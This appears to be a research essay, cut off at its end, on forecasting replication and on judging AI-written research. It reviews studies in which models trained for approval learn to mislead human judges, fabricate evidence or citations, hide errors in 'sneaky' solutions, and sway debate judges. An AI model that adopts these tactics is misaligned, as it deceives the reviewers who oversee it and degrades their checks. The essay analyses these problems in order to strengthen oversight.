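The Center for Open Science reports that in SCORE, 49% of the 164 papers replicated and the typical effect was less than half as large as in the original studies. Two independent teams had forecast whether 3,000 papers would replicate, one using surveys and markets and the other using the repliCATS procedure. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues (2026) scored both teams on 37 findings that had large enough independent replications.

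| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, median | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AUC, range | 0.72–0.82 | 0.68–0.81 |
| Accuracy, median | 73% | 68% |
| Accuracy, range | 68–76% | 59–78% |

The two methods performed about equally well. Of the 37 findings, one method predicted 27 correctly (73%) and the other 25 (68%), with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points for each percentage.

The Center for Open Science's press release gives higher success rates, 76% and 78%, from what it calls the "best performing metric". These are the highest values in the two accuracy ranges, although the press release seems to attribute each to the wrong method. The medians better indicate how the methods would do on new findings, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck.

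*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic findings in social psychology and decision-making. Of the 28 findings, 57% replicated, while the markets' forecast was 70% and the survey's was 65%. Each method was right about 18 findings (64%), whereas predicting success every time would have been right about 16. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the markets and 0.24 for the survey. Answering 57% for every finding would have scored about 0.245, so the survey's forecasts were barely more informative than the overall replication rate. Eight of the questions were unusually complicated because a successful replication had to reproduce a stated number of separate results.

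A decision market, in which the final prices determine which studies the organisers replicate, produced better results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), 162 social scientists traded on 41 online experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team replicated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the rest. The random choices gave traders a reason to bet on mid-priced studies, since those bets could otherwise never have paid out.

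Ten of the top 12 studies replicated (83%), as did four of the bottom 12 (33%). The average prices in the two groups were 0.87 and 0.30, so the forecasts were also well calibrated. Over all 26 replications, the Brier score was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for a survey of the same people. These scores probably overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because the team mostly left out the studies that the market was unsure about.

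The forecasts looked much worse under another definition of success. Holzmeister and colleagues also checked whether each replication's effect size fell within the range expected from the original result. By this measure, six of the top 12 studies failed but only three of the bottom 12. The range is wide when the original study was small, so a small study can pass even if its replication finds almost nothing. The forecasters had predicted statistical significance, so it would be unfair to fault them for this result. But anyone buying forecasts should make sure the forecasters are predicting the outcome that matters for the decision.

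### Experts, beginners and laypeople

Marcoci and colleagues compared 98 people with experience of judging research, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, with 88 beginners, who were undergraduates at one American university. The participants assessed 100 claims from preprints about the social side of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 29 of these claims later had a sufficiently large replication.

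After discussion, the beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced participants 61%. The two groups did not differ significantly on a measure that also considered how far each estimate was from the outcome. Neither group clearly did better than someone who predicted that every claim would replicate, who would have been right 66% of the time because 19 of the 29 claims did. Scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods did not predict how accurate participants' forecasts were before discussion.

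After discussion, beginners changed their estimates more than experienced judges did and became more confident. The accuracy of the beginner groups' combined estimates rose from 59% to 66%, while that of the experienced groups fell from 69% to 64%. With only 29 claims, these changes may be mostly noise, but they don't suggest that discussion improves experienced judges' forecasts.

People with even less training can beat chance. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020), 233 people without a PhD in psychology predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who also read a plain-language rating of the original evidence, such as "moderate evidence".

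Experience in the field doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Marcoci and colleagues cite an experiment in which cancer researchers, who had written an average of about 90 papers each, predicted the results of five replications in mice. None of the five replicated, and the researchers' predictions about statistical significance were right only 30% of the time. In another project, social scientists predicted the results of 22 tests of whether established theories applied in a new setting. Both the surveys and the markets were right 50% of the time. In Holzmeister's experiment, people were no more accurate on studies they felt they knew more about.

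The test of theories in new settings may be the most relevant to alignment research, where the important question is often whether a technique that worked on one model will work on the next. But the high accuracy figures come from forecasts of close repeats of the original experiment.

But the people in these studies were rarely specialists in the findings they were forecasting. Participants in the decision market rated their own knowledge at an average of 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. The COVID-19 preprints covered subjects as different as humour in Italy during the lockdown and the severity of the disease in older Mexican adults. Someone who has spent years running a certain kind of experiment might forecast its results better than any of these groups.

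### Machine forecasts

Automated forecasts would be much cheaper than surveys of people. SCORE paid for three AI systems that assessed replicability in different ways, including a prediction market in which all the traders were bots. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) designed the systems to predict experts' assessments. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, they report that the systems' forecasts had roughly the same spread as human judgements but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't.

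In 2025 the Center for Open Science began a public competition for automated forecasts. The table combines the results in the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The table's last two columns show how many claims replicated among the fifth that the models rated lowest and the fifth they rated highest.

| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
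|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | About 4 points below the highest | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 29% | 61% |

The models did much better in the second round than in the first. In the third round, they still ranked the claims fairly well but were badly calibrated, and the claims they rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, while those in the third came from a separate project on health behaviour. The replication rate also fell, from 55% in the second round to 46% in the third. Teams that had learned from the earlier results may have expected too many claims to replicate.

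The third round had only 41 claims, so part of the decline could be chance. But each round's results include only each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so the typical model did worse. An evaluator could use such a model to decide which papers to examine first, but should recheck its calibration whenever the papers come from a new field or a new kind of author.

### Why forecasters seem to do better than readers looking for errors

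The markets' 73% accuracy isn't comparable with the 29% of planted errors that the BMJ's reviewers found in their first paper, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but finds hardly any errors. It is fairer to say that the markets in the four early projects correctly predicted 28 of the 53 failed replications (53%) and wrongly predicted failure for three of the 50 findings that replicated (6%). That is a good result for people who mostly worked from the papers and the replication plans. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor, which had only the paper, flagged flawed and sound studies about equally often.

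One possible reason is that forecasters answer a definite question and don't have to explain what is wrong. A reader who finds a result suspicious but can't identify the flaw gets no credit in a count of errors, but can still give the result a 30% chance of replicating. The BMJ's reviewers probably had similar suspicions, since most of them recommended rejecting papers in which they had missed most of the errors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts about cancer research and about theories in new settings were no better than chance, even though the questions were just as definite.

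Forecasters also know that someone will eventually check their answers, but there is only weak evidence that this makes them more careful, even when accuracy earns them money. In the COVID-19 study, the experienced repliCATS participants received $200 and the beginners received course credit, regardless of accuracy. A separate team ran a market on the same claims in which traders' pay depended on the outcomes. The market got 69% of the claims right, compared with 66% and 64% for the repliCATS groups, a difference of one or two claims.

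Later scoring could also help forecasters learn from their mistakes, but they have rarely had the chance. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, wrote in a 2021 blog post that accuracy of 80–90% should be possible, and that the early markets were one-off events without feedback. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large scale. For now, the main benefit of later scoring is that it shows evaluators how far they can trust a group of forecasters, which they rarely learn about ordinary reviewers.

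Pooling forecasts should help, as pooling reviewers' judgments does. In the early markets, 90% of the improvement in accuracy came within the first 69 trades, so a market doesn't need many participants. But pooling can't remove a shared bias, such as the optimism that forecasters showed in nearly every project. In the COVID-19 study, the combined estimates of four to six people were about as accurate as individual estimates.

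The best explanation seems to be that papers contain a few simple cues to whether a finding will replicate, and that most people can use them. One cue is the p-value. Among the 103 early findings, 74% of those with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. These rates imply groups of 46 and 57 findings. Someone who predicted that every finding in the first group would replicate and none in the second would have been right 75 times out of 103, exactly as often as the markets.

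In the COVID-19 study, the market's organisers set the starting prices by p-value alone: 0.80 for claims with p ≤ 0.001, 0.40 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.30 for the rest. The starting prices were right for 76% of the claims, and the final prices, after trading, were right for 69%. The difference is only two claims, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but it clearly didn't improve them much.

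Statistically, findings with lower p-values should be more likely to replicate. If the true effect is exactly as large as the original study estimated, a replication with the same sample size has a 50% chance of being significant when the original p-value was 0.05, and an 80% chance when it was 0.005. A p-value just under 0.05 may also be a sign that the researchers tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

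Another cue is how surprising the claim is. People who had read only short descriptions of the 27 findings could have relied on little except how plausible each claim seemed, yet they beat chance. Plausibility and p-values together probably account for much of what forecasters know. Market prices contain some further information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups.

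Accurate forecasts are limited evidence of careful reading. A forecaster may correctly doubt that a finding will replicate because the paper reports a p-value of 0.04 and a startling conclusion, without noticing anything wrong with its methods. A forecaster may also correctly expect a flawed finding to replicate, because a close repeat of a faulty experiment can produce the same false effect.

### Using the cues on AI-written papers

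These cues all come from papers written by people and may mean something different in a paper written by an agent. A low p-value is useful evidence partly because trying a few analyses on random data is unlikely to produce one. A person who tries 20 independent analyses on pure noise has a 64% chance of finding at least one with p < 0.05, but only about a 10% chance of finding one with p ≤ 0.005. An agent that tries 200 has a 63% chance of finding one with p ≤ 0.005. If it reports only that analysis, forecasters who rely on p-values will be confident in a result that is due to chance.

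Plausibility is just as easy to manipulate. An agent can present a strange result as following naturally from earlier work, or test only claims that its readers already believe. Forecasters would then rate its papers highly whether or not the experiments were sound. An agent might learn to write this way from papers that succeeded with human readers, even if nobody trained it to mislead them.

Evaluators can partly protect themselves by giving forecasters the information that the cues used to convey. For p-values, this is the number of analyses the agent ran, which complete logs would show. Someone other than the agent should write the short description of each claim. The evaluator should also replicate a random sample of the agent's findings and check whether those rated at 80% replicate about 80% of the time. The sample should include some findings that forecasters rated highly, because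 replicating only the doubtful ones would not reveal overconfidence about the rest.

Many alignment experiments are easy enough to replicate that they don't need a forecast. If a second agent can rerun an experiment in an hour with new prompts on another model, nobody needs to survey 40 researchers about the likely result. Forecasts are more useful for results that are too expensive to replicate, such as those from a large training run. Evidence from the early markets suggests that a low forecast would be a good reason to abandon such a result or ask for more evidence, but a high forecast would be only mild reassurance.

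### Other measures of credibility

A finding that is likely to replicate may still fail other checks. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared several measures of credibility across SCORE's claims. The pairwise correlations among replication, reproduction and reanalysis were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between reproduction and reanalysis is probably inaccurate, because SCORE chose claims for reanalysis based partly on whether they had reproduced. The three measures correlated only weakly with other possible signs of credibility (median absolute correlation 0.08).

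The ranking of fields also differed between replication and reproduction. Education had the highest estimated replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). Economists share their data more often, which makes an analysis easier to repeat but doesn't make an effect more likely to appear in a new sample.

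Abatayo and colleagues also found that replication forecasts by people and machines had a median correlation of 0.23 with the results. This is lower than the 0.58 for the early markets, partly because it includes the automated systems that failed to distinguish good claims from bad.

Some of these correlations are low because each measure is noisy, but the checks also detect different problems. Improving a paper's code won't make a chance finding replicate, and a real effect can appear in a paper whose numbers nobody can reproduce. If an agent's result has an 85% forecast of replicating, the evaluator still has almost as much reason to run the code.

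## Judging authors that were trained to win approval

The BMJ's reviewers found 29% of the planted errors in a paper that nobody had adapted to get past them. AI authors may be harder to judge. A company can train a model on people's ratings, and an evaluator can ask an agent for 100 versions of a study and keep the one reviewers like best. Both apply optimisation pressure, the repeated selection or training of outputs for a judge's approval. This pressure makes the errors that the judge notices rarer, so a larger share of the remaining errors are ones the judge misses. A detection rate measured on ordinary human papers may therefore overestimate how many of an AI author's errors reviewers would find, even if AI systems make no unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.

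### The best of 100

Suppose a judge's score for a paper is the sum of its quality (how correct it is) and its persuasiveness (anything else that raises the score). Suppose also that, across the papers an agent might write, quality and persuasiveness are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The standard deviation of the score is then √(1 + 1) = 1.41 times that of quality. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scored of 100 papers scores on average about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean.

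*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the share of such a gain that comes from quality, which is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. Here that share is 1/2, so the winning paper gains about 1.8 in quality and 1.8 in persuasiveness. If persuasiveness has twice the standard deviation of quality, it has four times the variance, and quality's share falls to 1/5.

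| | Equally variable | Persuasiveness varies twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's gain in quality | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Winner's gain in persuasiveness | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Correlation of score with quality, all papers | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of score with quality, winners only | 0.39 | 0.21 |

Selection improves the papers in both cases, although they would have gained 2.5 if the judge had responded only to quality. But if the evaluator repeats the selection for many research questions and then asks the same judge which winners are flawed, the judge will be less accurate. The winners all have high scores, so their scores differ little and are a weaker guide to quality. With equal variability, the judge's validity falls from 0.71 to 0.39 among the winners, although the judge has not changed.

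These results depend on the assumed correlation between quality and persuasiveness. Selection raises quality by more than the table shows if the correlation is positive, as when an agent that understands its results also explains them well. It raises quality by less if the correlation is negative, as when an agent can tell a neater story by ignoring awkward results. When persuasiveness varies twice as much as quality and the correlation is below −0.5, choosing the highest score lowers quality on average.

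The assumption of independent normal distributions guarantees that a higher score means higher expected quality, but this did not always hold in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how it can fail, using an example with five possible outputs, one of which is rare and bad but scores highly. As the number of candidates grows, the true quality of the winner first rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because the rare output eventually appears in nearly every batch and wins. In a similar example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), such an output makes up 2% of the system's normal output. An experimenter who tested the judge on 50 ordinary outputs would expect to see it once, and would reasonably conclude that the judge was good.

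Training can make an agent routinely write a kind of paper that it would previously have written only once in a million attempts, whereas an evaluator who selects can only choose among papers that the agent would have written anyway.

### The hundred papers after training

In the earlier example of 100 papers, the judge caught 60% of the 30 flawed ones, and 18% of the approved papers were flawed. If training still leaves 30 papers flawed but lowers the detection rate to 20%, the judge approves 24 flawed papers and, as before, 56 sound ones. Of these 80 approved papers, 30% are flawed, the same share as before review.

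An evaluator without the ground truth would see only that approvals had risen from 68 to 80, which looks like progress and might partly be real. If training also reduced the number of flawed papers to 20, the agent would have become better at research. But the judge would approve 16 flawed and 64 sound papers, so 20% of the approved papers would be flawed, a slightly higher share than before.

### Human judges before and after training

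*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured such a change with human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the original model towards outputs with high predicted ratings.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and judges had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. The 35 reading judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 programming judges were students with experience in Python. Both groups earned more for correct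 verdicts. The ground truth came from readers without a time limit in the reading task and from an average of 34 tests per program in the programming task.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one based on general ratings of chatbots and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For programming, it rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

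| | Reading, general ratings | Reading, task-specific ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' errors, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. Judges caught 70% of the wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards. With the task-specific ratings, judges did worse than chance on the trained model's answers.

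The judges worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers as on the untrained model's. The reading judges used their full three minutes with both models, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The model's errors had changed. The untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model kept its argument consistent and invented more plausible evidence. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test.

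To test whether the imperfect rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval rose much less than it had after training on ratings. This reward evidently gave the models little reason to learn to seem correct. On the reading task, their arguments were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure.

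### How realistic was the training?

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, so hardly anyone could read one in three minutes. A reviewer with two hours for a paper would probably catch more, though reviewers often can't read everything behind a paper either. Wen and colleagues did not test how false approval changes with more time or more skilled judges. Their models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now old.

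A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were not given the passages, so they could not check answers against them. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

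Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used general ratings, but with a newer model that could reason before answering, and they gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human study, the programming task or the training on task-specific ratings. Wen's team defended the original design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They said that developers with less computing power often have to shorten texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model was meant to imitate people who lack the time to check long sources.

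The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF misleads people this much on questions a model can answer. When a model can find the correct answer and its reward depends on correctness, it gets more reward by giving that answer. But the critique doesn't change the finding that human judges approved more wrong answers after training. The experiment is better read as showing what happens when an author can't find the correct answer and its reward can't depend on correctness. Both conditions are common in difficult research, and they may often occur together in conceptual alignment work.

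### Later experiments on rewarded persuasion

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave right after a conversation. During training, the customers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants from the same training. When an assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the product was unsuitable, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. A measure of the model's internal beliefs suggested that its statements had stopped reflecting those beliefs, rather than that it had become much more confused about the products. These were again small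 models, and another AI system classified their statements, but scoring errors probably don't explain increases this large.

As a remedy, *RLHS* showed the simulated customers how their purchases turned out before they rated the assistant. Training on those later ratings raised satisfaction and actual benefit, and the resulting assistants also did better in a study with human users. The equivalent for research would be to reward an agent after someone tries to replicate its finding instead of after someone reads its paper.

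*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to play the prosecutor in historical London trials, where it had to persuade an AI juror using a fixed list of evidence. Its reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. Against jurors who started out doubtful, invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The share of trials with at least one invention reached nearly 100% against doubtful jurors, compared with 73% against neutral ones. If the same happens with reviewers, training an agent against sceptical ones could produce more fabrication unless they check the claims.

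Logical arguments also persuaded the juror, so the reward did not require dishonesty, but it treated honest and dishonest arguments alike. Wei and colleagues got the best compromise by combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. The trained models also became worse at recognising what they had made up, so an evaluator can't rely on asking an author which of its claims are true.

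*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied released models instead of training new ones. Across 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the citation fabrication rate was 4.8% for raw language models and 56.7% for versions further trained to be assistants. A simple scorer that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the cited works existed, rated the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

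That looks like an effect of rewarding assistants for appearing well sourced, but Naboulsi concludes only that this is possible. The assistants may instead have fabricated citations because they follow instructions, even when asked for citations they can't supply. A preregistered prediction that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting also failed. To show that the reward is the cause, researchers would have to change it during training, as the experiments on shopping and trials did.

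Replacing human judges with AI does not remove the problem. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) reports that AI reviewers score a paper higher when only its presentation changes.

### What persuading voters and donors can show

AI systems are now more persuasive than expert humans, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI system or a human persuader, and measured how far their opinions moved on a scale from 0 to 100. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by about 8 points, and the AI systems moved them by about 13. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, the AI still beat them by 4 points. In a separate experiment about donating part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised donations by 21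 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

These were ordinary released models instructed to persuade by providing information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. An AI limited to the debaters' message length and writing speed made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners hardly noticed whether the claims were true. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

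*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, reports in its preprint that 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but that where extra training made models more persuasive, it also tended to make them less accurate.

None of these results measures false approval of research, because a policy question usually has no right answer and someone who gives more to charity has not made a mistake. The listeners were also members of the public in a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, not specialists who had a paper and its code and whose job was to find fault. AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

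The finding about the number of claims is the most relevant to reviewers, because a research paper can contain hundreds. People also gave higher ratings to peer reviews padded with repetition. A limit on length might help, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited length and speed together, so we can't tell from their experiment which mattered. The opinion changes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that doesn't help an evaluator who has to decide within days.

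### Human authors write for reviewers too

Researchers also learn which framings referees like, and they send rejected papers to other journals. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models researchers who make several attempts and report the best one, and argues that AI increases the number of attempts by making each one easier. In the selection model with equal variability, the best of three drafts gains 0.6 in both quality and persuasiveness, the best of 100 gains 1.8, and the best of 10,000 gains 2.7. By this measure, AI authors differ from people only in degree, and each extra attempt adds less than the one before.

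Human authors polish their papers too, so the rates at which reviewers detect errors in them already reflect an ordinary amount of polish. But training for approval discards the errors that reviewers find, and experimenters who plant errors don't. A model can also learn from thousands of ratings and apply the same habits in every paper it writes, whereas a human author learns from a few dozen reviews over a career.

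### Rewarding work that is easy to check

Training can also make work easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model solved school maths problems while a smaller one learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The large model was rewarded most for solutions that the small model accepted and that were correct, if it was in the helpful role, or wrong, if it was in the "sneaky" role. In each round, the small model trained on solutions from earlier rounds, including wrong ones written to deceive it.

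People with 45 seconds per solution then judged the helpful solutions, and they became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. By the end, the solutions were correct much more often than before training and just as easy to check. The same training that taught the model to write clearly also taught it to hide its mistakes in the sneaky solutions. People became worse at spotting these mistakes, although this result comes from a pilot study that the team considers potentially flawed.

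When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. Rewarding true correctness greatly reduced the rise in false approval in Wen's experiment, but it can also leave judges with correct work that is hard to verify. The easy-to-check solutions were right less often than those from training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution to make it easier to check. The rewritten solutions looked clearer and were no less accurate, but the team has not yet tested them on people.

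The original method needs problems with known answers, because otherwise a trainer can't tell a helpful solution from a sneaky one. Code, proofs and experiments that are easy to replicate can provide those answers. For conceptual research, a trainer would have to use experts' verdicts instead, and the author could again learn to win the experts' approval without being right.

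## Helping the judge with discussion, critics and debate

An evaluator who doesn't control an AI author's training can't reward it for writing work that is easy to check, but can still help people judge the finished study. Several judges can discuss it, an AI critic can list possible flaws, or two AI systems can argue about whether it is right. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they are meant to help people supervise AI work that they could not judge well alone. This help can make judges more confident without making them more accurate, so the best experiments measure both confidence and accuracy.

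### How a debate works

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Training rewards each debater for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy is to defend the truth, and the judge only has to follow the dispute rather than solve the problem.

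The usual baseline for debate is a single advocate, who argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Experimenters assign the advocate the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the advocate scores 50%. This is a pessimistic model of an AI author, since most authors are wrong less often and few try to deceive.

### The first experiments with human judges

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds to answer each question, using the story alone, the story with short excerpts the writers had chosen, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments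 had no clear further effect.

The writers had not replied to each other, which might have explained the failure. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. The judges answered 72% of the questions correctly with the arguments and counter-arguments, and 75% with only the story and excerpts, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges who saw arguments were also more often confidently wrong, although this stopped after a scoring change discouraged answers that judges were less than 75% sure of.

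Two later experiments used similar questions but didn't let the judges read the story. The debaters could read it and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, and replaced them with GPT-4 in some sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI debaters. Its program wrote 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often human judges were right.

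| | No help | Single advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Some of the rise from 60% to 88% must come from the quotations rather than the arguing, because judges without help saw none of the story. Parrish's judges already had the excerpts and gained nothing from the arguments. Debate's ten-point lead over a single advocate, which appears in two of the three rows, is better evidence that an opponent helps.

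That lead depends on how well the advocate can deceive. Human advocates for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 in the same role did so only 13% of the time, so an opponent had few mistakes to correct. Current models are much more persuasive, so the results with human debaters are the better guide.

A reviewer with a ten-page paper is much like Parrish's judges, who could look at the evidence themselves, while a reviewer with an agent's enormous log files is more like the judges who never saw the story. Debate may help the second reviewer mainly by having two opponents with different motives pick out the lines worth reading.

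### Persuasive debaters and confident judges

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were by selecting their best arguments, this time with an AI judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advocates did, because selection helped advocates for wrong answers more than advocates for right ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to debate, instead of selecting their best arguments, also raised accuracy. If this holds for people and for research, optimising an author to be persuasive would make a judge less accurate when the author argues alone, but could make the judge more accurate when an equally trained opponent replies.

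Both results come from questions about stories, where the judge could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without trustworthy quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. In a debate about an experiment, a line of code or a log entry that the judge can open would serve the same purpose, but many conceptual claims have no equivalent.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also reports that, among AI systems, stronger judges did better while stronger deceptive debaters were no more successful. This is encouraging, but the questions did not get harder as the models improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

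In both experiments with human judges, the judges' confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to whether they were right. When Khan's judges only read debate transcripts, they were at least 75% sure in 65% of the debates, and they were right in 94% of those. When Michael's judges were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

Many of the mistakes in Michael's debates look avoidable. In a third of these mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the argument that had changed the judge's mind. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. These figures come from only about 24 mistaken verdicts, but requiring another round after a judge changes sides would take little extra effort.

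### Debates about contested and unfamiliar claims

Judges of research usually have opinions before they start, unlike people answering questions about a story they have never seen. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides in a debate or one side as a single advocate, and could cite reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, while with a single advocate it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over the single advocate was small enough to be due to chance.

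Much of the single advocate's harm came from persuading judges to abandon correct answers. About half of the judges who started with the right answer switched when the advocate argued for the wrong one. The advocate also made judges overconfident. Their Brier scores, on which lower is better, were 0.335 after sessions with an advocate and 0.231 after debates. Assigning 50% to each answer would have scored 0.25, which is better than judges did after hearing only one side.

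The most recent experiment gave a weaker result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges to choose between two short statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single advocate.

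The rise of 16 points was statistically significant, but the judges started below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. We therefore can't be sure that judges did better than chance after a debate, or better than those who heard one advocate. The debaters had no source text to quote from, which may explain why this result is so much weaker than Khan's.

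Weaker AI models were unreliable substitutes for the human judge. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

### Discussion and voting

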